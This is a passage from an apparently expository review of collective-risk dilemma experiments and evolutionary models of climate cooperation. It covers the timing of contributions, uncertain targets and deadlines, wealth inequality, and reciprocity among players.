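| Late | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Early | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compensator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A strategy is an equilibrium if no other row earns more in its column. Defection is an equilibrium at any risk. Above 50 per cent risk, early giving, late giving and wait-and-see are also equilibria, and in all three cases each player pays the fair share and keeps 20 euros. But if a wait-and-see player meets an early giver, the pair misses the target, because the wait-and-see player sees a payment and gives nothing, and the early giver has finished paying.

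Two conditional cooperators who play each other both lose, because each waits for the other to contribute first. Among defectors, however, they earn exactly what defectors earn, so they can become common by chance. In the one-round game, by contrast, a few fair sharers among defectors earn less than everyone else, so they have to spread against selection until they reach the tipping point. At 90 per cent risk, once conditional cooperators make up more than one ninth of the population, an early giver earns more than a defector, because the early payment prompts them to contribute too.

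With a second round, more than 95 per cent of random starting populations learned to reach the target at 80 per cent risk, compared with 63 per cent in the one-round game. The lowest average payoff across all risk levels was also more than 17 per cent higher than with one round.

The timing of contributions depends on the risk of loss. When the risk is between 50 per cent and about 67 per cent, early contributors are the majority, which Hilbe and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators. At higher risks, contributions shift to the second round. When loss is certain, late contributions are twice as common as early ones, the ratio expected if the three cooperative equilibria were equally common, since two of them involve contributing late.

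The payoffs may explain why early giving loses its lead. A conditional cooperator who meets a late giver holds back, and the pair fails, although a late payment would have let it succeed. This mistake costs (r − 1/2)E, or 4 euros at 60 per cent risk and 16 euros at 90 per cent. So conditional cooperators do worse as the risk rises, and early givers lose the partners who gave them an advantage.

### Ten rounds

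A year earlier, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* had simulated the full ten-round game of 2008. With that many rounds, there are too many strategies that respond to each partner separately to list them all, so the simulated players respond only to the total in the pool, through the thresholds described earlier. A player who makes up for others pays 4 euros while the pool is below the threshold and nothing once it is above, and a player who rewards others does the opposite.

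Players start with random thresholds and payments, and contributions settle within about 200 generations. At 10 per cent risk, contributions fall to zero. At 90 per cent risk, players pay half of their endowment on average, and more than 80 per cent of games reach the target, compared with half of the student groups.

Players can pay 20 euros over ten rounds in 8,953 ways. At high risk, the dominant one is to pay nothing for five rounds and then 4 euros in each of the last five. The paper calls this "fair rational" because players pay their fair share at the time given by backward induction, which means working out the best move in the last round first and then reasoning back to the beginning. The simulated players don't reason this way. The pattern spreads because players who follow it earn more.

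The same study tested how durable the pattern is by starting with populations in which everyone behaved alike and measuring how long that behaviour remained in the majority. It compared late giving with never giving, giving everything, giving 2 euros every round, and giving 4 euros in each of the first five rounds and then nothing. Late giving lasted longer as the risk rose, and at the highest risks it outlasted all the others.

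Hilbe and colleagues found a milder form of this delay in simulations with 2, 6 and 12 rounds. Average payments in the last round were close to the maximum, but some players always paid early. In the two-round game with six players, payments in the last round could make up 90 per cent of the total. The delay persisted when players could also pay half of the maximum in a round. Some early payments may be due to mutation, which keeps introducing players who pay at random times.

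### Why free riders cannot exploit late givers

The longer a player waits, the fewer ways there are to pay exactly 20 euros by the deadline:

| Rounds without paying | Ways left to pay exactly 20 euros |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8,953 |
| 1 | 2,907 |
| 2 | 784 |
| 3 | 161 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 |

If the pool is still empty after five rounds, the six players can reach 120 euros only if each pays the maximum in every remaining round. If one of them withholds even 2 euros, the others cannot make up for it and the group fails. At 90 per cent risk, a player does better to keep paying at every point. One who does so ends up with 20 euros, while one who stops before the first payment can expect 4 euros, and one who stops before the last, having paid 16, can expect 2.40.

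Hilbe and colleagues describe late giving as a form of self-commitment. By contributing nothing early on, players give up the chance to compensate for others later. This credibly signals that they will not contribute more than their share, so everyone has to contribute or face the loss.

By contrast, in a group whose members each pay 2 euros a round, a free rider makes the group fail and gains nothing if the others stick to 2 euros. But the other five can afford to pay more, and if each raises their total from 20 to 24 euros, the group still succeeds. The free rider then keeps 40 euros and the others 16, so people copy the free rider.

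Defectors can spread only after players who compensate for others become common. This can happen among steady givers, because compensators behave just like them as long as nobody free rides. Similarly, in the two-round game, compensators earn as much as early givers in a population of early givers, so they can spread by chance. At 90 per cent risk, a defector earns more than an early giver once compensators exceed 44 per cent. In a population of late givers, a compensator sees no payment in the first round, pays twice and ends up with nothing. Compensators therefore cannot spread there, and defectors have nobody to exploit.

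A group of late givers has no margin for error. Reaching the target takes thirty payments of 4 euros, and if players accidentally missed 1 per cent of them, about a quarter of groups would fail. In the simulation, errors instead occur when players copy strategies, and more frequent errors make success less likely. A ten-round strategy contains thirty numbers, so an error rate of 3 per cent for each number would change three in five copies.

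This account of late giving also implies that players start later when they can pay more per round. In the 2012 simulations, which confirm this, players who can pay at most 2 euros per round have to pay in every round to raise 20 euros each, while those who can pay up to 10 euros start in the ninth round. People who overestimate how much they will be able to pay later would therefore start too late, which the study gives as a reason for making the true maximum known. For a country that delays cutting emissions, the maximum would be the fastest cut it could actually make.

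### Larger groups and longer games

Small groups cooperate more easily than large ones, as in the one-shot game. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues with six rounds and a risk of 80 per cent, pairs almost always reached the target and kept half of their endowment. Groups of 12 usually failed, and their average payoff was about a fifth of the endowment, the same as players can expect if they give nothing. In the 2012 simulations, larger groups started to contribute only at higher risks, because a single player is less likely to decide whether the group reaches the target.

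Playing more rounds partly offsets the effect of group size. In groups of six, a longer game raised the average payoff whenever the risk was above 50 per cent, most clearly at intermediate risks such as 80 per cent. Some groups still failed with 12 rounds and a risk close to 100 per cent.

Extra rounds help even though players hardly use the early ones. Hilbe and colleagues explain that early contributions matter while a population is still learning to cooperate, because they prompt conditional cooperators to join in. Once most players cooperate, late contributors are harder to exploit, so contributions move towards the deadline. The early rounds remain useful because they help the population recover if cooperation collapses.

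Hua, Hui and Liu (2023) model a different form of conditional cooperation in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions*. Defectors decide whether to cooperate in later rounds based on whether the risk exceeds the level they tolerate and whether enough players cooperated at the start. High risk favours cooperation in this model too.

In these models, extra rounds increase contributions because players can respond to one another. Hilbe and colleagues write that the flow of information matters, not the amount of time that passes. The experiment by Duffy and colleagues casts doubt on whether this is why people give more in longer games. They had students play the chip game with one round or four, and with or without the bonus for completing the project.

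Students gave significantly more with four rounds, as Schelling would have expected. But they did so even without the bonus, when the theory of Marx and Matthews predicts no contributions. They also gave about as much when they could not see what the others had given. Without that information, nobody can test the others' good faith, so Schelling's mechanism cannot explain the increase. Unlike in the collective-risk dilemma, every chip in this game pays something even if the project fails, and nobody risks losing their savings. So the result does not refute the model, but it shows that longer games can raise contributions for reasons that the model leaves out.

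### Interest on early payments and a noisy target

In these games, players lose nothing by giving late, because a euro counts the same in round 1 as in round 10. The 2012 study changed this by adding interest to the pool. Interest matters only if it is high enough for a small early payment to replace a larger late one. At 10 per cent a round, for example, 2 euros paid in round 1 would grow to about 4.70 by round 10, enough to replace a final payment of 4 euros. At 1 per cent, they would grow to only about 2.20.

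When early contributions earned enough interest, players contributed mostly in the first half of the game, regardless of group size. They also began contributing at a lower risk, and could reach the target with less than half of their endowment. But the outcome was less stable than when players waited, because early contributions gave other strategies an opportunity to invade.

An uncertain target reduces success more. At high risk, groups reached a known target 95 per cent of the time. Adding random noise to the target lowered success to 80 per cent, and adding more noise lowered it to 50 per cent. Risk also had to be higher before players contributed. Fewer players contributed their fair share, while more contributed nothing or more than their share.

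Uncertainty about the target hurts groups that contribute late. If everyone pays the maximum in only the last five rounds, the group collects exactly 120 euros. If the true target is as likely to be above 120 as below it, the group fails half the time, however small the uncertainty. The group could build a safety margin only by starting earlier, which would again let some players leave the extra payments to others.

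Players in the study still contributed late when the risk fell gradually as contributions rose, instead of depending on an all-or-nothing target. In another variant, ten players moved one after another instead of all deciding in each of ten rounds, which was less efficient at high risk.

### Is this why people in the laboratory pay late?

Like the simulated players, the students in 2008 paid more in the second half of the game, but Hilbe and colleagues found that at 90 per cent risk the simulated players delayed much more. They suggest three reasons. The students could respond to individual players or to the latest round, while the simulated players see only the total. The students played only once, so they could not learn from experience. And they may have had motives that the model leaves out, such as loss aversion or a feeling that everyone should pay a fair amount each round.

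Later experiments with the same rules and a known deadline also found only mild delay. Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran one that did not mention climate change. In their control groups, six players together paid about 12 euros per round, the amount needed to stay on course for the target. Contributions dipped slightly after round 5 and recovered in round 10. In the model's dominant pattern, the group would pay nothing for five rounds and then 24 euros a round. However, only 11 of the 72 participants gave 2 units in every round.

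Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, provide the most detailed evidence on why people delay. Their control treatment repeated the 2008 game at 90 per cent risk with 30 groups, in pounds instead of euros. Average payments stayed below 12 pounds a round until round 8, so these groups did fall behind and then catch up.

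However, the players did not all wait and then pay together. A player's first payment predicted their total well, with a correlation of 0.61. Some correlation is expected because the total includes the first payment, but it would be only about 0.3 if the ten payments were unrelated. Of the 180 players, 65 gave less than the fair share. The more of these low givers a group contained, the more the other players paid, and in most groups the others made up the shortfall.

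In the model, players give late to avoid being exploited. Everyone pays nothing at first, so no one can tell from early payments who will pay more, and everyone ends up paying the same. In the laboratory, late payments seem to come largely from players who are being exploited. They start by paying their share, notice that others are paying less, and pay more towards the end to save the group. They can do this only because they started early, which left them enough rounds to add to what they had already paid. Contributions therefore rise towards the deadline in both cases, but the causes appear to be different.

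Experienced players may still behave more like the model. Hilbe and colleagues expect people who play repeatedly to delay more as they learn and other motives fade. An experiment could test this by letting the same people play many games with changing partners. If the model is right, generous players' first payments should shrink from game to game, and low givers should lose their advantage as the others stop leaving themselves room to compensate for them.

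## Recurring losses, uncertain targets and unequal wealth

In the games with a known deadline, players lose nothing by waiting to contribute, because the loss can strike only after the last round. Floods, droughts and heatwaves can strike at any time, and more than once. In 2018 Maria Abou Chakra and colleagues added such losses to the game in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*. In most variants of their game, players do best by contributing at once.

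### Losses that can strike in any round

In each round, every player first decides how much to pay into the pool. A disaster then strikes with probability r(C), which falls as the total in the pool, C, grows. It destroys a fraction α of the money each player still has, and players carry the rest into the next round. In a two-round game, a player who starts with E and pays g1 and then g2 can expect

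π = (1 − αr(C2)) × [(1 − αr(C1))(E − g1) − g2],

where C1 and C2 are the totals in the pool after each round.

Even mild losses add up under this rule. If a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of striking in each of four rounds and takes 30 per cent of what players have each time, players who contribute nothing lose 48 per cent of their money on average. In the simulations, players in four-round games contributed sizeable amounts to avoid intermediate losses, while players in one-round games contributed only when α was large.

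The formula also shows why early payments are better. Suppose a player plans to pay x in total, and the other players have fixed their own payments, which put C into the pool in round 1. Paying x in round 1 instead of round 2 leaves the final total unchanged, but it raises the amount in the square brackets by

α[r(C)E − r(C + x)(E − x)].

The advantage of paying early is never negative, because an early payment lowers the risk in round 1 and a disaster cannot destroy money already spent. This is a new calculation, which assumes that the player could still afford x after a loss. If the loss can strike only in the last round, the risk in round 1 is zero and the advantage disappears.

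Abou Chakra and colleagues ran simulations with up to four rounds and varied when a loss could strike.

| When a loss can strike | When players contribute |
| --- | --- |
| In every round | Most in the first round |
| Only in the first round | Only in the first round |
| Only in the last round | Just before the loss if the risk falls steeply at a threshold, otherwise about evenly |
| In one round, chosen at random | Early, with a total similar to that for a loss in the last round |

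Waiting is best only if players know when the loss will strike and can remove most of the risk with a late effort. Players can contribute early even if losses are not catastrophic, as long as their contributions reduce the risk. In a one-round game, groups of eight gave less than pairs, but recurring losses offset much of the effect of group size.

One of the paper's reviewers found an error in the first draft's payoff formula, in which a loss in round 1 did not reduce the money that players carried into round 2. The team corrected the formula and replied that the simulations had not used it. The reviewer also asked what "wait and see" and "act quickly" meant in a model whose strategies consist of thresholds and payments. The team answered that many strategies lead to the same payments, so it now called the two patterns behaviours. Finally, the reviewer asked whether the model was meant to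 describe what people do, since most nations do little about climate change. The team reworded its conclusion to say which behaviour would be advantageous.

Another reviewer asked how the study had kept the overall risk the same between games where losses could occur once and games where they could occur several times. Players who face a possible loss in every round face more risk in total, so they have reason to contribute more as well as earlier. The comparison of total contributions therefore mixes the effect of recurring losses with the effect of greater total risk. The argument for contributing early doesn't depend on that comparison, because it compares two ways of timing the same contribution in the same game.

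This reviewer's main complaint was that most people already accept the need for early action and the open question is how to bring it about. The reviewer suggested an experiment with real people, but the published paper contains only simulations.

### How steeply the risk has to fall

In the 2008 game, the risk stays the same until the group reaches the target and then drops to zero. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, worked out what happens when it falls in other ways. In their one-round game, each of the N players pays a fraction c of their endowment, so the pool contains a fraction c of the group's money and the risk is r(c).

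A player who pays slightly more gives up money that they would have kept with probability 1 − r(c). In return, the risk to everything else they have falls a little, but only by 1/N of what it would if everybody paid more. The cost and the benefit are equal when

−r′(c)(1 − c)/N = 1 − r(c),

where −r′(c) is the steepness of the risk curve. The larger the group, the steeper the curve has to be.

If the risk falls linearly from 100 per cent when the pool is empty to zero when everyone has paid in their whole endowment, the solution is c = 1/(N + 1). Pairs pay a third of their endowment and groups of six pay a seventh, although every group would do best if its members paid half. Players in groups of six can expect to keep 12 per cent of their endowment when they pay a seventh, compared with 25 per cent if they all paid half.

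Hagel and colleagues also studied S-shaped curves, which approach the sudden drop of the 2008 game as they become steeper. The table applies their condition to groups of six, with a risk that starts near 100 per cent and falls fastest when the pool contains half of the group's money. (The figures are new calculations.)

| Share of the group's money in the pool while the risk falls from 88% to 12% | What each player pays | Remaining risk |
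| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% to 70% | 31% | 87% |
| 40% to 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 46% to 54% | 52% | 25% |
| 48% to 52% | 52% | 12% |

With the most gradual of these curves, players give almost a third of their money and still face an 87 per cent risk. They don't give more because each player would bear the full cost of a larger contribution but share its benefit with the whole group.

A steep curve makes cooperation more stable but harder to start. While the pool is nearly empty, the risk barely changes when someone contributes a little more, so copying does little to favor generous players. Hagel and colleagues found it very difficult to simulate cooperation starting from zero contributions on such a curve. This resembles the coordination barrier in the one-shot game.

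Players could also care about the spread of their possible payoffs, not just the average. Those who disliked risk sometimes contributed substantially more than risk-neutral players, who cared only about the average. Players who liked risk behaved much like risk-neutral ones.

### When nobody knows the target

A steep drop in risk helps only if players know where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated uncertainty about the target from uncertainty about the size of the loss. In their game, ten players each decide once how many chips to contribute, up to ten at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Each contributed chip pays every player €0.05. If the group contributes fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15. This loss is a fixed sum, unlike in the 2008 game.

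If everyone else contributes 15 chips, a player who also contributes 15 pays €6 and gets back €7.50. A player who contributes nothing gets €6.75 but loses €15, ending up €9.75 worse off. Contributing 15 chips each is therefore an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by free riding. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can supply 150 chips alone. The players therefore have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

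If the loss is instead equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20, the average is still €15 and even a €10 loss would make contributing worthwhile, so the incentives stay the same.

An uncertain threshold changes the players' incentives. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip contributed beyond the first 100 reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05 per chip. An expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who paid €1 for it, but €2 to the group. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each player earns more by leaving the expensive ones to others. Below 100 chips, even a cheap chip returns only half its price, so nobody has a reason to contribute anything. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which free riding earns a player more whatever the others do.

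Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, with ten groups for each version. The instructions did not mention climate change. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. A spinning wheel then settled anything uncertain.

| What was uncertain | Mean number of chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
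| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, two groups failed, each because one person gave far less than they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, only four of the 20 groups gave enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and their chance was never above 20 per cent. But the students did not behave exactly as the theory predicts. About three in ten gave nothing, and slightly more gave ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

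The incentives suggest how precisely players must know the threshold for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the possible values span w chips, an expensive chip returns €0.05 + €15/w to its buyer, which covers its €1 price only if w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg later ran the experiment with narrower ranges, as Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) recount in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. No group avoided the loss with a range of 30 or 20 chips, but four in ten did with a range of ten. Cooperation therefore reappeared where the incentives predict it, although most groups still failed.

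Not every experiment finds that uncertainty is so harmful. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* reports that an uncertain threshold did not change contributions when they were added together. It did great harm when the lowest contribution determined the outcome, because nobody could make up for a low giver. When contributions are added together, whether uncertainty hurts depends on the range of possible thresholds and the size of the loss. If the range is narrow or the loss large enough, each player still has a reason to contribute.

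### Warnings in the middle of the game

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as it approaches. To test whether this would help, Hurlstone and colleagues gave 40 groups of six the ten-round game with a 90 per cent loss. When players knew that the target was $120, 90 per cent of groups contributed that much. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, only 30 per cent did. Two more sets of groups started with this range, but an unexpected message before round 6 narrowed it. When the new range was $84 to $156, only 40 per cent of groups contributed $120. When it was $108 to $132, 70 per cent did. With only ten groups in each set, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance.

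A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), by Hurlstone and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five. The groups started with a target between 50 and 150 tokens. Before round 6, some learned that it was between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155. Both sets of groups then contributed much more, but only 28 per cent of those given the first range and 36 per cent of those given the second reached 150 tokens. Among groups that had faced a target between 100 and 200 from the beginning, 28 per cent reached 150 tokens.

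Surprisingly, groups that knew the target did not always reach it. All groups that knew it was 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64 per cent of those that knew it was 150 did. The higher target required players to give up three quarters of their endowment instead of half.

Giving late does best when the target is known, but in this experiment it would have made the warnings useless. Five players who can pay at most 4 tokens a round can raise only 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had paid nothing by the time of the warning could not have reached 150. The groups in the experiment still had a chance because they had been contributing from the start.

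### Who pays when some players are richer

With equal endowments, a player in a successful group gains nothing by quitting as long as they pay at most rE. If players differ in wealth and also have assets outside the game that the disaster would destroy, the limit for player i becomes

g ≤ r(E_i + A_i),

where A_i is the value of those assets.

Suppose three rich players have 60 euros each, three poor players have 20, and the target is 120. At 90 per cent risk, the limit is 54 euros for the rich and 18 for the poor. The rich could pay for everything at 40 euros each, or the poor could give almost all they have and leave the rich to pay 22 each. At 50 per cent risk, the limits are 30 and 10 euros, and the group can succeed only if everyone pays half of their money. But if each rich player also has 20 euros of outside assets at stake, their limit rises to 40 and they could again cover the whole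 target. (These are new calculations.)

This fits the conclusion of *Under high stakes and uncertainty the rich should lend the poor a helping hand* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2014). In its evolutionary model, the rich contribute on behalf of the poor only when the rich have outside assets worth protecting.

If the risk falls gradually, the equilibrium determines who pays. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* derives the payments for one rich and one poor player when the risk falls linearly, reaching zero when both have given everything. With endowments E_R and E_P, the rich player pays (2E_R − E_P)/3 and the poor player pays (2E_P − E_R)/3. Both therefore keep the same amount, a third of their combined wealth. If the rich player has more than twice the poor player's endowment, the poor player pays nothing and the rich player pays half of E_R.

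Poor players have to contribute more if rich players become safe at a lower pool total. Suppose the rich player has 4 units and the poor player has 1, and the rich player's risk falls to zero once the pool contains a tenth of their combined wealth. The rich player then contributes nothing and relies on the poor player, who contributes half a unit. A country that can protect itself with little effort may therefore leave the work to countries that cannot.

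In the repeated version of this model, rich and poor players form separate populations, and players copy only others of their own class. When heavy losses were possible in every round, the rich gave more than 60 per cent of their initial wealth. Both classes contributed early unless the loss could occur only in the last round.

### Copying across classes

Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Simon Levin found in 2014 that when the rich and the poor can copy each other, the rich generally contribute more and often make up for the poor's smaller contributions. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) uses the same set-up. A fifth of the population of 200 is rich and has four times the endowment of the poor. Cooperators of either class contribute a tenth of their endowment, and a group of six succeeds if it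 collects three times the average contribution.

One rich and one poor cooperator are enough to reach this threshold, but a group with no rich members needs five poor cooperators. About a quarter of groups have no rich members. A rich player's contribution is therefore more likely to decide the outcome, which gives the rich a stronger reason to cooperate.

In the 2014 model the risk is fixed, whereas in the 2024 model it falls as more groups succeed. The population in the 2024 model spends most of its time around a state in which about 83 per cent of the rich and 78 per cent of the poor cooperate, and on average 84 per cent of groups succeed. The risk there is below 10 per cent. A fixed risk would have to be above 25 per cent to achieve the same success.

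The result depends on whom people copy. Pacheco and Santos call the tendency to copy one's own class homophily. When people copy only their own class, the rich continue to cooperate, but only about a quarter of the poor do, and far fewer groups succeed. Adding a small number of poor players who always cooperate can partly offset this. In the 2014 model, the contributions of the poor could also collapse under strong homophily.

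This may be largely because players compare payoffs without allowing for differences in wealth. A rich cooperator in a successful group ends up with 2.25 units and a poor defector with 0.625. With the selection intensity of the 2024 model, the poor player copies the rich one 99 per cent of the time, although cooperating will not make them rich. They would copy a rich defector just as readily. The poor therefore cooperate partly because they imitate rich players who happen to cooperate, and they stop cooperating when they imitate only each other. Governments probably know that a rich country's policies are not the main reason for its wealth, so the model probably overstates how readily poor countries would follow rich ones.

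Players who learn from their own results don't make this mistake. Merhej, Santos and colleagues simulated such players in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk* and found that inequality can hinder cooperation. In their simulations, inequality also made the rich richer and the poor poorer.

### Rich and poor in the laboratory

In experiments, richer players do not reliably contribute more than poorer ones. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, participants with smaller endowments contributed significantly more than richer ones, and sometimes twice as much. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed disproportionately, in groups of four where two players had £20 and two had £10. Both results contradict the equilibrium for gradually falling risk and the evolutionary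 models, in which the rich contribute more.

Intermediate targets may help. In a 2011 experiment, Manfred Milinski, Torsten Röhl and Jochem Marotzke had groups of six play the ten-round game with a known final target, and gave some groups another target to reach by the middle of the game. Hurlstone and colleagues recount that contributions stayed roughly level without the intermediate target. With it, they peaked midway, dropped sharply and then rose again. Groups with an intermediate target were also modestly more likely to reach the final one, and Milinski and his colleagues concluded that such targets can encourage rich and poor to cooperate. An intermediate target makes waiting costly, as a loss that can strike early does in the 2018 model. Players can also see halfway through whether the others are contributing, while there is still time to respond.

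## An experiment with an uncertain deadline and the model built to explain it

Giving late protects players from free riders when everybody knows the deadline, but it is risky when nobody does, because the game may end before they contribute. To test how people handle this uncertainty, Fernández Domingos and colleagues had 246 participants, mostly students in Brussels, play in 41 groups of six.

The payment rules were the same as in the 2008 experiment at 90 per cent risk, except that players had 40 units worth 0.75 euros each instead of 40 euros. They could see what each group member had paid in the previous round but not the running total, which they had to estimate after every payment.

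In the control version, the game ended after round 10. In the other two, the computer rolled a virtual die after each round to decide whether to stop, starting after round 8 in one version and round 6 in the other.

| Version | Groups | Chance of stopping after each round | Chance of reaching round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed end | 12 | none until round 10 | 100% |
| Random end from round 8 | 14 | 1 in 3 | 44% |
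| Random end from round 6 | 15 | 1 in 5 | 41% |

All three versions last ten rounds on average, and the players knew this. But the average understates the risk of an early end, because a few very long games raise it. More than half of the games with a random end stop before round 10. If the random end starts from round 8, the game must continue after two throws to reach round 10, which has a probability of (2/3)² ≈ 0.44. If it starts from round 6, the game must continue after four throws, which has a probability of (4/5)⁴ ≈ 0.41.

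A group that pays 12 units a round, the steady pace of the 2008 game, is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed under either random ending. The same is true of a group of the late givers who dominate the ten-round simulations, since they pay nothing in the first five rounds and need all of the last five to reach the target. To be sure of reaching it, a group has to pay 15 units a round if the game can stop after round 8 and 20 if it can stop after round 6. Paying early does not raise the total a successful group pays, but it exposes the early payers to free riders, who can hold back and leave them to cover the shortfall in the remaining rounds.

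### Faster payments, similar success

| | Fixed end | Random end from round 8 | Random end from round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that reached the target | 8 of 12 | 9 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| Members of successful groups who paid less than 20 | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| Who paid exactly 20 | 44% | 31% | 19% |
| Who paid more than 20 | 38% | 44% | 50% |

The success rates do not differ significantly (a chi-squared test gives P of about 0.50), but this is weak evidence that uncertainty does no harm, because the experiment was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Eight successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate between about 35 and 90 per cent, and seven out of 15 with one between about 21 and 73 per cent. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2021) summarise several such experiments in *Modeling behavioral experiments on uncertainty and cooperation with population-based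 reinforcement learning*, and write that high timing uncertainty appears to influence success, but less strongly than uncertainty about the target.

The dice also ended the games that could stop after round 6 unusually early. About six of these 15 games should have reached round 10, but only two did, which had a probability of about 2 per cent. Based on the number of groups still playing in each round, these games lasted about 8.5 rounds on average instead of the promised ten, while the games that could stop after round 8 lasted about 10.2. Some of the lower success rate may therefore be due to bad luck.

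The short games show how much early payments mattered. A group paying 12 units a round needs ten rounds to reach the target. Of the games with a random end from round 8, only six lasted that long, but nine groups succeeded. Of those with a random end from round 6, only two lasted that long, but seven groups succeeded. At least eight groups therefore reached the target in games that ended too early for a group paying 12 units a round to do so.

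When the game could end at random from round 8 onward, groups contributed close to the 15 units a round they needed to be safe, and successful groups reached the target in round 8 on average. When it could end from round 6 onward, groups contributed more at first, but less than the 20 units a round they needed, and successful groups again finished around round 8. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players hesitated to contribute even more in the first rounds because they were unsure others would do the same.

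When the deadline was fixed, all the failing groups came very close to the target. They differed from the successful groups mostly in the last two rounds, when the successful groups contributed slightly more than before and the failing groups slightly less.

### Fewer equal shares

Among members of groups that reached the target, the share who paid exactly 20 units fell from 44 per cent with a fixed deadline to 19 per cent with the most uncertain one. A simple test of the difference gives P of about 0.01, but it overstates the evidence because it treats players as independent, although members of a group react to each other.

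Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this polarisation and think it may reflect two kinds of people, those who dislike risk and prepare for a short game, and those who like it and count on a long one. Haste alone may also produce unequal totals. In ten rounds, a player who has paid too much can ease off while the others catch up. A group that hurries to 120 units in six or seven rounds has less time to even out contributions. Everyone also stops once the group reaches the target, whatever they have paid.

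Uncertainty also affected early payments. The team treated the first five, four or three rounds, depending on the version, as the first half of the game and compared how many players paid more than 10 units in each half. With only three rounds, passing that mark required the maximum payment every time. Under both random endings, more members of successful groups passed it in the first half than in the second. With a fixed end, slightly more passed it in the second half.

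### Do players respond to each other?

The team correlated each payment with the total the other five members had paid in the previous round. A positive correlation means that people pay more after the others have paid more, as in a group version of tit-for-tat, while a negative one means that they pay more after the others have paid less, to make up for the low payments.

| | Groups that reached the target | Groups that failed |
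| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed end | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Random end from round 8 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random end from round 6 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Only the correlations of 0.28 and 0.27 are statistically significant. Even these are modest, since the others' previous payments account for about 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in what people paid.

The significance is also overstated, because the analysis counts the 408 decisions behind the correlation of 0.28 as separate observations, although they come from only 54 people in nine groups. Such a correlation could appear even if people did not react to each other. If some groups are generous throughout and others are not, generous players will mostly have generous companions.

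A regression in the preprint's supporting information addresses part of this problem by controlling for the size of the pool, the player's remaining money and the player's own last payment. Under both random endings, people still paid more after the others had paid more. If the others had paid 2 units more in total, the odds of a higher payment rose by about 35 per cent with a random end from round 6 and by about 27 per cent with one from round 8. With a fixed end, there was no significant effect in the first half of the game. In the second half the odds fell by about a quarter, which fits the pattern of players paying more at the end to save a group that has fallen behind.

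Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that reciprocity appears important for success when the deadline is uncertain. The experiment cannot show that reciprocity causes success, because it did not assign people to reciprocate. A group of reciprocators could also fail by matching each other's low payments, but the near-zero correlations in the failed groups suggest that this was not the usual way to fail.

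### Five strategies

To explain these results, the team built an evolutionary model with five strategies, based on what people had done in the laboratory:

- Always-0 pays nothing.
- Always-2 pays 2 units in every round.
- Always-4 pays 4 units in every round.
- The compensator pays 2 units in the first round. After that it pays 4 if the other five members paid little in the previous round, and nothing if they paid a lot.
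- The reciprocal player also starts with 2 units, but then pays 4 if the others paid a lot and nothing if they paid little.

The threshold between "little" and "a lot" is 10 units, half of the most that five people can pay in a round. Under all five strategies, players stop paying when the group's total reaches 120 units. People in a population of 50 copy each other's strategies by the Fermi rule. An embedded Markov chain with five states, one for each strategy that the whole population could adopt, gives the share of time that each strategy prevails.

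The outcome is simple to work out by hand when all six members of a group play the same strategy. In a group of reciprocal players, for example, everyone pays 2 units in round 1, so the pool holds 12. Each player has seen the others pay 10, which is enough for a reciprocal player to pay 4 in every later round. The pool then grows by 24 a round, reaching 108 after round 5 and 132 after round 6.

Under the rule in the preprint, compensators contribute nothing if the others contributed more than 10 units in the previous round, and otherwise contribute 4. In a group of compensators, the others' first-round contributions total exactly 10, so each player contributes 4 in round 2. The others' total is then 20, so each contributes nothing in round 3, and they keep alternating between 4 and nothing. The group has 108 units after round 8, adds nothing in round 9 and reaches 132 in round 10.

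| Everyone plays | Round in which the group reaches the target | Each has then paid | Expected payoff, fixed end | Random end from round 8 | Random end from round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-0 | never | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always-2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Always-4 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Compensator | 10 | 22 | 18 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Reciprocal | 6 | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

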